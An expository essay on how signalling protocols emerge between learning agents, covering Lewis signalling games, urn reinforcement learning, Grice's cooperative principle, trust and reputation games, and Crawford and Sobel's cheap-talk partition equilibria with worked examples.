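# Shared-intent assumptions and the emergence of communication between learning agents

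## Senders, receivers and what a shared aim means

Emergent communication is the appearance of a working system of signals among agents that start without one. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, a robot, or a computer program that learns by trial and error. At first the agents can send each other signals, perhaps sounds or symbols, but have no agreement about what they mean. Sometimes both sides come to rely on the signals, and sometimes the signals remain noise. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all tried to explain why. An old and popular answer is that the agents must share an aim, or at least assume that they do.

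That answer treats several conditions as one. Two agents can want the same thing without knowing it, and one agent can trust another whose aims are quite different. These distinctions are easiest to see in the smallest game in which a signal is useful.

### The two-state game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969. The world is in one of two states, each with probability one half. The sender sees the state. The receiver does not, and must choose between two actions, one right for each state. Both agents earn 1 if the action fits the state and 0 if it does not. Without communication, the receiver can only guess, and both earn 0.5 on average. If the sender uses symbol A for the first state and symbol B for the second, and the receiver answers A with the first action and B with the second, both earn 1 every time. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph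 that translates between game theory and machine learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) therefore puts the gain from communication in this game at exactly 0.5.

A protocol maps states to symbols and symbols to actions. The pairing of symbols with states is arbitrary, so the swapped protocol, with B for the first state and A for the second, earns 1 just as reliably. The sender and receiver each have four fixed rules to choose from, which makes sixteen combinations. Two of them earn 1, two earn 0 because the receiver reads each symbol the wrong way round, and the other twelve earn 0.5 because at least one agent does the same thing whatever it sees. Two pairs that learn separately can therefore end up with opposite protocols, in which case the sender from one pair will fail in every round with the receiver from the other.

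Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both good protocols are equilibria, but there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender picks symbols by tossing a coin and the receiver guesses without looking at them. A sender who began to report the truth would gain nothing because the receiver ignores the symbols, and a receiver who began to look at them would learn nothing because they are random. Babbling yields half the maximum payoff, and it is an equilibrium even though the two agents' interests agree perfectly.

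Messages in this game are cheap talk. Sending or receiving them has no direct effect on payoffs, they bind nobody to any later action, and no outside party can verify them, so a sender can lie freely. (Signals that take substantial resources to produce work differently, since spending those resources can itself be evidence.) Garrido-Merchán's general construction adds a round of messages before the agents act in any game with private information, and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Every equilibrium of the original game survives in the enlarged one, with uninformative messages that everyone ignores. Cheap talk can thus add good outcomes to a game but cannot remove the bad ones, and two agents that end up ignoring their channel have settled on an equilibrium, though a poor one.

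### Agents that learn by trial and error

Equilibrium analysis identifies the protocols that would last once in place, but not whether agents would ever reach one. Most experiments on that question use reinforcement learning. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes this as a family of techniques for training a system when the main teaching signal is a reward for success or failure. The agent follows a policy, a rule that fixes how likely it is to take each action in each situation. It acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts the policy towards actions that brought higher rewards. It cannot learn the value of an action it never takes, so it has to make some choices at random, which is called exploration. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues,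 2016), for example, the agents chose at random 5% of the time.

When several agents learn at once, the simplest approach is to make them independent learners, each treating the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is exactly right only while the others' behavior stays fixed. If they are learning too, an action that used to earn a reward may stop earning it because the partner has changed.

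*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a very simple version of such learning for the two-state game, using only urns and balls. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each symbol, and each urn starts with one ball for each of the two actions. To make a choice, an agent draws a ball at random from the urn that matches what it has just seen. It then returns the ball and, after a win, adds another of the same kind. For example, if the sender draws A in the first state and the receiver responds with the first action, they win, and each becomes a little more likely to make the same choice the next time it draws from that urn.

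Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that this is enough. With probability 1, the proportion of rounds that the two agents win tends to 1, and they settle on each of the two protocols with probability one half. Babbling is still a possible resting point, but an unstable one. The proof uses the quantity *Q* = *a*₁*b*₂ − *b*₁*a*₂, where *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the shares of the sender's balls that are A-balls and B-balls in the first urn, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ are the shares in the second. *Q* is zero exactly when the sender uses the two symbols in the same proportions in both states, so that a symbol gives the receiver no information. The proof shows that reinforcement, on average, pushes *Q* further from zero. A chance run of wins under one protocol changes the mix of balls in the urns, which makes further wins under that protocol more likely.

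The theorem does not extend far beyond two equally likely states. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied the same learners with any number of states and signals. The expected payoff still rises on average and converges, but the final protocol can contain synonyms and bottlenecks. With three equally likely states and three signals, two states may share one signal while the third state has the other two. The agents then succeed in two rounds out of three, although a perfect protocol, which would have given both a higher payoff, was available from the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) likewise concludes from the wider theoretical literature that there are many equilibria and no guarantee of reaching the best one.

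### The joint exploration problem

More elaborate learners often fail to start communicating. Foerster and colleagues described the difficulty early on. A sender that finds a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly and acts on it. If the receiver does not, training discourages the sender from sending the message again. Likewise, the receiver benefits from attending to messages only once they mean something. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) calls this a joint exploration problem.

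Babbling is fragile with the urns because the faintest regularity in the sender's messages gives the receiver something to learn from. Here it is often more stable. Eccles and colleagues explain that if the task has a single best policy for a receiver without messages, a receiver facing nearly random messages still does best to ignore them. The two-state game with even odds is an exception, because the slightest regularity makes one action better than the other. If the odds are nine to one, the receiver does well by always taking the action for the common state. It should switch on hearing B only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to use B in the rare state as in the common one. Until then, the sender's efforts have no effect on what the receiver should do. Designers also often give agents a small bonus for varied choices, to keep them exploring, which makes babbling harder to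 escape because it pushes the sender's messages back towards noise.

To tell whether a pair has moved beyond babbling, one has to examine both the sender and the receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) supplied the usual terms in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

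An agent's messages can match its actions without affecting the receiver. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on games in which both agents saw a new table of payoffs each round, exchanged messages without penalty and then acted. The two agents' payoffs differed but partly overlapped. An agent's messages came to predict its own next action, which looks like an announcement of intent. The experimenters then trained the agents again, this time replacing every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent, so that nothing either agent sent could matter. The link between message and action was about as strong as before (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest games, on a measure of how much a message reveals about the sender's own action). The link came from the design of the networks, in which the same internal layers fed both the choice of action and the choice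 of message. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. A correlation between what an agent sends and what it does is therefore weak evidence of communication until someone has checked whether the messages affect the receiver.

Eccles and colleagues built the two measures into training. In their first task, each agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit. The sender picks one of 20 symbols, the receiver must name the sum of the two digits, and both earn 1 if the answer is right. A receiver that ignores the symbols can average no more than 0.1. In 50 runs without any added training terms, no pair learned to use the channel. When the sender's training included a term that favours different messages for different observations, 98% of runs succeeded. With a term that favours receivers whose actions vary with the messages, 88% succeeded, and with both terms every run did. Successful pairs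 ended with average rewards above 0.9.

Neither term tells the agents what any symbol should mean, and most ways of satisfying them are useless for adding digits. They get the agents to use the channel, after which the ordinary reward can shape the protocol. The order of events in training fits this account. When the receiver was under pressure to listen, the sender's potential gain from the channel rose before the receiver's, and pressure on the sender reversed the order. In a longer game, in which one agent can see a treasure and only the other can reach it, the two terms together raised the success rate from 28% to 94%. Many of those protocols were still partial, typically with the sender reporting on a single tunnel and leaving its partner to search the rest.

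Both agents received the same reward in all of these runs, so a conflict of interest cannot explain the 50 failures. The failure is not unique to one laboratory's task, since *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) also describes learning agents that end up ignoring the channel and acting only on their own observations. Identical rewards give agents a reason to develop a good protocol, but do not ensure that they find one.

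### Three senses of shared intent

One meaning of shared intent is identical rewards, where the designer gives both agents the same reward after every round. This is a property of the payoffs, so it holds whether or not either agent can represent it.

In a second sense, a shared aim means that the receiver or the sender believes the other wants the same thing. This belief can be false, as when a swindler's victim trusts the swindler. Agents who do want the same thing can also lack the belief, as when two allies each suspect the other of working for the enemy and one ignores the other's truthful warning.

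The third and most demanding meaning is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry explains it with a class waiting for a late instructor. Each student may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that nobody else does. Once a student announces it aloud, each knows that the others know, each knows that the others know that, and so on without end. A shared aim in this sense requires that sender and receiver want the same outcome and have common knowledge that they do. David Hume came close to this idea in the eighteenth century when he defined a convention as "a sense of common interest" that each person feels and also notices in others, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) entry. His example was two people in a rowing boat who come to row in time with each other without any promise.

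Philosophers have wanted something so strong because each agent's choice depends on what it expects of the other. A sender in the two-state game should use A for the first state only if the receiver is likely to read it that way. The receiver will read it that way only if it expects the sender to use it so, which depends on what the receiver thinks the sender expects, and so on without end. Common knowledge resolves this regress, but common knowledge of a shared aim resolves only part of it. Two agents who know that they both want the action to match the state still have no reason to prefer A over B as the signal for the first state. They need a precedent or a lucky accident for that.

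The urn learners do not reason about any of this and store only counts of balls. The sender's urns contain no model of the receiver or its wishes, yet the pair arrives at a perfect protocol with probability 1. In this simplest case, communication requires neither belief in a shared aim nor common knowledge of one. However, the people who set up the game fixed a rule under which both learners win or both lose.

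Much the same is true of most experiments with artificial agents. A simple reinforcement learner has a policy and a reward but no beliefs about its partner's goals, so any assumption of shared intent must lie outside the agents. Usually it lies in the reward, which all the agents share in the representative studies that Lazaridou and Baroni survey. Sometimes the training method contains it as well. In one of the two methods that Foerster and colleagues tested, error corrections pass from the receiver's network back into the sender's during training, so the sender's messages change in whatever way reduces the receiver's error. Eccles and colleagues drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a listener assumes the speaker is being cooperative. Their listening term builds in that assumption by pushing the receiver to act on messages before it has any evidence that they are worth acting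 on. They recognise that this habit makes an agent easier to exploit when interests partly conflict.

Buyers and sellers, or advisers and the people they advise, ordinarily have partly conflicting interests of this kind, yet they do talk to each other. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved that such parties can pass on some information by cheap talk, though only in coarse terms, if their interests are close enough. This adds a weaker candidate to the list: enough common interest to make a message worth sending and heeding. Does communication between agents that start without a language need identical rewards, a belief in a common aim, common knowledge of that aim, or only some such overlap? If it needs one of these, what else must be in place before the agents begin to talk?

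## The argument that listeners must presume a common purpose, 1969 to 1985

The argument that listeners must presume a common purpose comes largely from two philosophers who wanted to explain human language. Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, treated language as a way for people with a common interest to coordinate their actions. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, held that hearers work out what a speaker means by presuming that the speaker is cooperating. Together they suggest that a listener who presumed no common purpose would have no reason to act on a signal and no good way to interpret it. Both texts make more qualified claims than that, and an argument built from them supports a weaker conclusion.

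### Signals as coordination

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White had questioned whether language could rest on convention. They objected that conventions are agreements, and that nobody could have agreed on the first words without already having words to agree in. Lewis replied that a convention can form without any agreement. When a telephone call drops, both parties want to be reconnected, which happens only if one redials while the other waits. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local calls used to cut off after three minutes, residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. It would have worked almost as well for the other party to ring back, as long as everyone expected that instead.

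Lewis called such situations coordination problems. Two or more people must each choose based on what they expect the others to choose, and their interests mostly coincide. In at least two of the possible outcomes, everyone would lose by changing their own choice, and nobody wishes that any one of the others had chosen differently. A solution becomes a convention when everyone in a group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. *Convention for One* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, and extends it to a single person whose arbitrary habits coordinate their past and future selves.

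Signals fit this pattern. Lepore and Stone give the standard example in *David Lewis on Convention*. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the defence. This is the two-state game with lanterns as its symbols. A lantern's meaning consists of the two men's expectations about when the sexton will hang it and how Revere will respond. One lantern means "they are coming by land" and "defend the land route" equally, because nothing in the game separates the report from the instruction.

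Lewis required only that "coincidence of interest predominates" among the parties to a convention, so their interests can partly conflict. In one of his examples, two people want to meet but prefer different places. The two people's payoffs for the same outcome differ by at most 0.5, while payoffs for different outcomes differ by as much as 1.5, so each would rather meet at the other's favourite place than not meet.

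He did not argue, however, that regular behaviour is impossible without it. He considered only cases that have it, and his definition excludes the rest. Suppose everyone at a party dresses alike, but many guests would enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. Nobody gains by dressing differently, so the pattern is an equilibrium, but Lewis denied that it is a convention because these guests wish that others would break it. The definition also excludes the urn learners, because they expect nothing of each other. Lepore and Stone make a similar point about honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to nectar even though individual bees may have little choice about how to dance or respond. Lewis thus described one way a signalling system can be sustained, and left open whether there are others.

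### What Grice's hearers presume

Grice began with people who already share a language. In his example, a driver with a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, though the passer-by has not said so, because he assumes that the reply is relevant. It would not be relevant if the passer-by believed the garage was shut. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. Hearers can work it out because they presume that speakers follow his cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Its maxims include giving enough information, not saying what one believes to be false, being relevant and being clear.

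The common purpose can be slight and short-lived. Grice wrote that two people mending a car together have a "common immediate aim" even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Listeners also drop the presumption when they have evidence against it. A speaker can openly refuse to cooperate, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. He can also break a maxim quietly, and is then liable to mislead.

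Quiet violation shows that interpreting a remark is separate from believing it. Suppose the passer-by knows that the garage is shut and wants the driver to go away. The driver reasons as before, recovers the suggestion that the passer-by intended, and walks to a locked garage. His presumption of cooperation was false, but it still led him to what the passer-by wanted him to think. Grice's principle explains how hearers get from words to intended meanings, but it does not establish that they should act on those meanings. Because the calculation starts from the conventional meanings of the words, it also cannot explain how agents without a language acquire their first signals.

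Grice asked what entitles hearers to the presumption. He noted that people learn to talk cooperatively in childhood and that telling the truth is easier than inventing lies, but he thought this a dull answer and wanted to show that the practice was reasonable. For a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, like the joint repair of the car, but quarrels and letters did not fit. He then proposed that anyone who wants what conversation can provide, such as information or influence over others, must have an interest in exchanges that are worthwhile only if the participants generally cooperate. He was uncertain whether this could be proved. His proposal is close to an argument from incentives, which can be checked using the two-state game.

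### The argument in steps

1. A receiver acts on a message only if it expects to do better by acting on it than by ignoring it.
2. A sender makes its messages depend on what it knows only if it gains from the receiver's response.
3. Under pure conflict, whatever one side gains the other loses.
4. Under pure conflict, therefore, no dependable signal lasts. If it helps the receiver, the sender abandons it, and if it helps the sender at the receiver's expense, the receiver stops heeding it.
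5. Where a signal does last, the interests of sender and receiver must overlap.
6. A receiver that heeds a signal must therefore presume that the sender shares its purpose.

An example of the fourth step keeps the two equally likely states but reverses the sender's payoffs, so that the sender earns 1 when the action does not fit the state and 0 when it does. The receiver still wants a fit. If the sender starts by using A for the first state and B for the second, the receiver wins every round once it learns this code. The sender does better to swap the symbols, and then wins every round until the receiver swaps its reading of them. The sender then has reason to swap back. Lying every time does not help the sender for long, because a receiver that knows the sender always lies can take the opposite of each message and be right every time.

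The same reasoning rules out weaker links between symbol and state. Let *s* be the probability that the sender uses A in the first state, and *t* the probability that it uses A in the second. If *s* is greater than *t*, A is evidence for the first state and B for the second, so the receiver's best reply is to take the first action on A and the second on B. But the sender then does best by always using B in the first state and A in the second, which makes *s* smaller than *t*. The same argument applies in reverse if *s* is smaller than *t*. In any equilibrium, therefore, *s* equals *t*, which means the sender is babbling.

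Either side can hold the other to this result by tossing a coin, which the sender would use to choose its symbols and the receiver to choose its action. Either policy gives each side an average payoff of 0.5. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so neither side can expect more against an opponent that plays well. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, obtain the same result in a version where the receiver can choose any action from 0 to 1. Once both sides know that the sender is hostile, the sender tells the truth exactly half the time and the receiver picks the midpoint whatever it hears.

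The second step is a little too strong. A sender that does not care what the receiver does, such as a resident giving directions to a stranger, loses nothing by telling the truth, so a truthful protocol can still be an equilibrium. That equilibrium is weak, though, because a sender that became careless would have no incentive to be truthful again.

If interests conflict only in part, it is the third step that fails. Suppose the sender earns 1 when the action fits the state, and also a bonus of 0.4 whenever the receiver takes the first action. In the second state the sender would like the bonus, but a lie would bring it only 0.4 and the truth brings it 1. Both sides gain from the honest protocol, although they do not want the same thing. With a bonus above 1, the sender would prefer the first action in both states, and the receiver could no longer rely on its messages. (Crawford and Sobel's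 theorem deals with a finer range of conflicts.)

The argument therefore shows that communication cannot survive when both parties know their interests are completely opposed. The sixth step goes further by treating any overlap of interests as a shared purpose, and by turning a fact about the parties' interests into something the receiver has to believe.

### A friend or an enemy

Receivers are often unsure whether a sender shares their interests. Suppose the sender is a friend with probability *p* and otherwise an enemy. A friend wants the receiver's action to match the state and always reports the state truthfully, while an enemy wants a mismatch. The receiver knows *p* but not which kind of sender it has met. The two states are again equally likely.

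If the receiver acts on every message, an enemy does best to lie every time, so the receiver is right with probability *p*. It would be right half the time if it ignored the messages, so acting on them is better only if *p* is greater than 1/2. At *p* = 0.8, the receiver is right in 80% of rounds, and it is reasonable to trust the sender even though one sender in five is an enemy that wins every time. Those enemies do better than the known enemy in the pure-conflict game, who wins only half the time, because the receiver thinks they are probably friends.

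At *p* = 0.4 the outcome changes. If enemies always lied, only 40% of messages would be true, and the receiver could reverse every message and be right 60% of the time. But enemies would then do better to tell the truth. The only stable arrangement is for enemies to lie just often enough that half of all messages are true. If *q* is the probability that an enemy lies, this requires

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1/2, so *q* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*)).

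When *p* = 0.4, *q* is 5/6, and the messages are worthless to the receiver even though two in five senders are friends reporting the truth. When *p* = 0, the case of pure conflict, the formula gives *q* = 1/2, which amounts to tossing a coin.

If one state is more common and occurs with probability *r*, always taking the action for that state is right with probability *r*. If enemies always lie, heeding every message is right with probability *p*, so it is the better policy only when *p* exceeds *r*. With *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, for example, a friend truthfully reports the rare state with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while an enemy falsely reports it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A report of the rare state is then true only about 31% of the time, and the receiver should disregard it even though most senders are friends.

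How confident the receiver must be also depends on the stakes. If it gains *g* by acting on a true message and loses *l* by acting on a false one, it should act only if the message is true with probability greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). Lewis worked out thresholds of this kind for coordination in general. In one of his examples, two people earn 3 each if both choose their first option and 1 each if both choose their second. If the row player chooses the first and the column player the second, both lose 26, and the remaining combination gives them nothing. By choosing the first option rather than the second, the row player does 3 better if his partner chooses the first and 27 worse if his partner chooses the second, so he needs to be more than 90% confident that his partner will choose the first. The two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so he has no reason to doubt his partner's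 motives, but sharing an aim does not give him that confidence. In a more extreme example, a millionaire offers to divide a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them first sends him $10. All of the men want the same outcome, but Lewis thought it practically certain that the millionaire would never have to pay.

### Trust that an enemy can earn

In a single round the receiver can rely only on *p*. Over several rounds it can also check earlier messages against what happened, which seems to let evidence replace presumption. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analysed how far this works when one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An agent becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, so it can benefit from being reliable even without a binding contract. It can also benefit from building a reputation and then exploiting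 it, so an enemy may tell the truth for some time in order to be believed when it tells one well-timed lie.

A two-round game is enough to show the effect. The second round is worth five times as much as the first, and the receiver learns after the first whether the message was true. With *p* = 0.8, the receiver will heed a sender that has not yet lied. An enemy that lies at once wins 1 but reveals itself as an enemy, and can then expect only half of the remaining 5, for a total of 3.5. An enemy that tells the truth first wins nothing in that round and 5 in the next. Every enemy therefore starts with the truth, so the receiver learns nothing from a truthful first message about which kind of sender it has met, and enters the second round with its confidence unchanged.

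With *p* = 0.4, the messages would be worthless in a single round. With two rounds, there is an equilibrium in which enemies tell the truth in the first round two times in three. The first message is then true 80% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3), so it is worth heeding even though the sender is more likely to be an enemy than a friend. After a true first message, the chance that the sender is a friend rises to one half, and the receiver heeds the second message two times in five and otherwise guesses. An enemy's expected payoff is 3.5 whether it lies in the first round or waits, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. Early messages are informative without any shared purpose because enemies want to be trusted later.

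Ettinger and Jehiel recount how German counter-intelligence tried this tactic on Moscow during the Second World War. After capturing radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, the Germans used them to keep sending Moscow accurate and important information, apparently to preserve its trust until a decisive moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got word to Moscow that the Gestapo controlled the radios.

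Ettinger and Jehiel also tested the idea in the laboratory, with a twenty-round game similar to Sobel's. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's action was from the truth. In the main version, the human senders had to lie in about half the rounds but could choose when, and receivers knew the overall rate. Roughly 27% of senders told the truth in the first four rounds and lied in the fifth. They outnumbered the machines, so a sender who had told the truth for four rounds was more likely to be a deceiver than a machine. Receivers trusted such senders too much, and the deceivers earned more than other human senders.

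Equilibrium theory predicts that deception would be less common and less profitable than this. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that about three-quarters of the participants reasoned crudely, with receivers assuming that human senders were as likely to lie in one round as in any other. For a receiver who assumes this, each truthful message doubles the odds that the sender is a machine, so four in a row raise the probability from 20% to 80%. But the same share of crude reasoners cannot explain why use of the tactic dropped to 5% of senders when the game ended right after the fifth round.

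### Sufficient confidence

In every version of the friend-or-enemy game, the receiver's decision depends on how likely the message is to be true, and the sender's motives matter only because they affect that probability. The argument therefore supports presuming that the message is likely enough to be true, given the odds and the stakes, and does not require certainty that the sender shares the receiver's purpose. Lewis himself wrote that a person has decisive reason to do his part if he is "sufficiently confident" that the others will do theirs, and Grice's hearers presume cooperation only in the absence of signs to the contrary. Ordinary people seem to reason similarly. *Do Liars Believe?* reports an experiment in which most receivers thought, on the whole justifiably, that enough senders were honest to make trust worthwhile, although many of the same people lied when it was their turn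 to send.

Even a real common aim may achieve nothing if the listener doubts it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but whom the decision maker suspects of bias. A biased adviser always wants as high an action as possible, so a report that favours a high action damages the reputation of whoever makes it. An unbiased adviser who hopes to be believed in future therefore has a reason to avoid such reports even when they are true. If she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information in equilibrium.

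## Crawford and Sobel's 1982 result on cheap talk between partly aligned parties

In the two-state game, a sender with a small bonus for one action could still tell the truth, but the receiver could learn nothing from a sender with a large bonus. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied the cases in between. They let the truth vary along a continuous scale, so a sender could exaggerate a little or a lot, and worked out how much information the receiver still gets.

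### The model

In the standard example, the truth θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then picks an action *y*. The receiver's loss is (*y* − θ)², so it wants the action to equal the truth. The sender's loss is (*y* − θ − *b*)², so it wants the action to exceed the truth by *b*, a bias that both sides know.

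Suppose a manager knows what a project will cost, which could be anything up to $1 million, and a finance director sets its budget. The director wants the budget to equal the cost. If *b* is 0.05, the manager wants it to be $50,000 higher. Both want more expensive projects to get larger budgets, but they disagree by a fixed amount about how large.

If the director expected exact reports and believed them, the manager could overstate a cost of $400,000 and get a budget of $450,000. The director might respond by subtracting $50,000 from every report, but the manager would then do best to add $100,000. Any protocol that reveals θ exactly fails for the same reason whenever *b* is above zero. The protocol has some message for the value θ + *b*, and a sender whose true value is θ gains by sending that message because it produces exactly the action the sender wants.

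### Why coarse reports survive

Coarse messages can work because they rule out small exaggerations. If the manager can only call a project "cheap" or "expensive", she may want a slightly larger budget for a cheap project than she would get by calling it "cheap", but calling it "expensive" could get her far more than she wants.

Suppose the sender divides the scale at the points *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ = 1, and reports only which interval contains the truth. Every value in that interval is equally likely, so the receiver minimises its expected loss by choosing the midpoint. Now take a sender whose truth lies exactly on the boundary *t*ᵢ. It must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. If it preferred the upper one, so would senders slightly below the boundary, and they would abandon the protocol. Indifference requires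 the sender's ideal action, *t*ᵢ + *b*, to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [ (*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) − (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) = 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. The sender is always tempted to exaggerate upwards, and a longer upper interval offsets this temptation because its midpoint is further away.

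If the first interval has length *L*, the next has length *L* + 4*b*, the one after that *L* + 8*b*, and so on. The lengths of *N* intervals add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this total must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals fit only if

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

Economists call the result a partition equilibrium, and babbling is the case with a single interval. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of the game takes this form, apart from differences in how the sender words its messages. They also proved that the interval structure holds for a wide range of other payoffs and probabilities, though the intervals need not grow by a constant amount.

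### Worked examples

With *b* = 0.05, three intervals fit, because 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, but four do not, because 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133. The other two are 0.2 and 0.4 longer, with lengths of 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. The receiver responds to the three messages with actions of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733, or budgets of about $67,000, $300,000 and $733,000.

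A sender whose true value is at the lower boundary, 0.133, would like an action of 0.183. The first message yields 0.067 and the second yields 0.3. Both are 0.117 away from what the sender wants, so it is indifferent between them. A sender at 0.1 would like 0.15, which is closer to 0.067, so it sends the first message. A sender at 0.2 would like 0.25, which is closer to 0.3, so it sends the second.

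Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12. The truth falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the receiver's expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. Here it is (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12, or about 0.016. Under babbling it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so three rough messages remove about four-fifths of the receiver's loss.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Receiver's expected loss |
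|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With *b* = 0.1, the second interval must be 0.4 longer than the first, so the single boundary is at 0.3. With *b* = 0.25, it would have to be longer by 1, the length of the whole scale. The first interval would then have zero length, so babbling is the only equilibrium.

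### Partial agreement

Parties with conflicting interests can still communicate when exact honesty fails. In this example, communication stops only when the bias reaches a quarter of the scale. Exact honesty can also survive a small bias if the truth can take only separate values, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose the sender wants the action to be half a unit above the true value. Naming the next value up would raise the action by two units, so the sender does better to tell the truth.

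In all of these equilibria, the receiver knows that the sender wants something different. The finance director knows that the manager wants a bigger budget and still listens to her. So communication requires neither identical rewards nor a belief that the rewards are identical. That belief would even harm the director, who would then take inflated figures at face value.

Overlapping interests do not always make communication possible, however. At *b* = 0.25, sender and receiver still agree that a higher truth calls for a higher action. Honest reports would also benefit both, reducing the receiver's expected loss from 0.083 to zero and the sender's from 0.146 to 0.063. Yet they cannot communicate in equilibrium, because if the receiver believed the sender's reports, the sender would exaggerate.

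A larger vocabulary does not help either. With a thousand messages and a bias of 0.05, the sender can still bring about at most three different actions, and the extra messages become synonyms or go unused. Garrido-Merchán treats this as a hard limit on how much learning machines with partly conflicting rewards can communicate, whatever their design. This claim goes further than the theorem, which does not establish that learners will reach an equilibrium or that they cannot spend a long time out of one.

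The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium a pair will reach. At *b* = 0.05, babbling is still possible, as is a protocol with two intervals split at 0.4, which gives the receiver a loss of 0.023. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides prefer the finest partition before the sender learns the truth. Once the sender learns it, it may prefer a different equilibrium. If the truth is 0.45, the sender wants an action of 0.5, which babbling would produce, whereas the three-interval protocol produces 0.3.

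Joseph Farrell, who wrote a 1996 survey of cheap talk with Matthew Rabin, tried to narrow the choice of equilibria by assuming that the two sides share a rich language, so a sender can always say something unexpected, such as "my number is above 0.9". Farrell argued that the receiver should believe such a statement if the senders it describes are exactly those who would gain from being believed, and that an equilibrium is implausible if a statement of this kind would upset it. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments that borrows Crawford and Sobel's title, point out that this test is too strict here, because it rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists. A later test rejects an equilibrium only if the sender with the lowest possible number would rather reveal it. At *b* = 0.05, a sender at 0 wants an action of 0.05 and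 would get 0 by revealing its number. It prefers that to the 0.5 it gets from babbling or the 0.2 it gets from the two-interval protocol, so both fail the test. The three-interval protocol passes because it gives the sender 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is.

Finding a good equilibrium can also be computationally hard. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied games with finite lists of states and actions that don't fall on a neat scale. They proved that even deciding whether the receiver can do better than babbling is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem quickly as the lists grow. But the sender's best equilibrium is easy to compute if the receiver has only two actions or the number of states is fixed.

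### Changing the rules

The bound depends on talk being free, unenforceable and confined to a single round. Relaxing any of these conditions can let more information through.

One remedy is to penalize lying. Suppose an exaggeration of size *x* reduces the sender's payoff by *cx*², and the scale has no upper end. In one equilibrium, the sender overstates the truth by exactly *b*/*c*, and the receiver subtracts the same amount and so always learns the exact truth. With *b* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.5, every report is 0.1 too high. The sender does not exaggerate further because the extra penalty would cancel the gain. Blume and colleagues describe a more general version of this result by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who call the pattern language inflation. Messages can also be credible without having a literal meaning. In the economist Michael Spence's signalling model, a message is credible if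 sending it would reduce some senders' payoffs so much more than others' that those senders would not imitate it.

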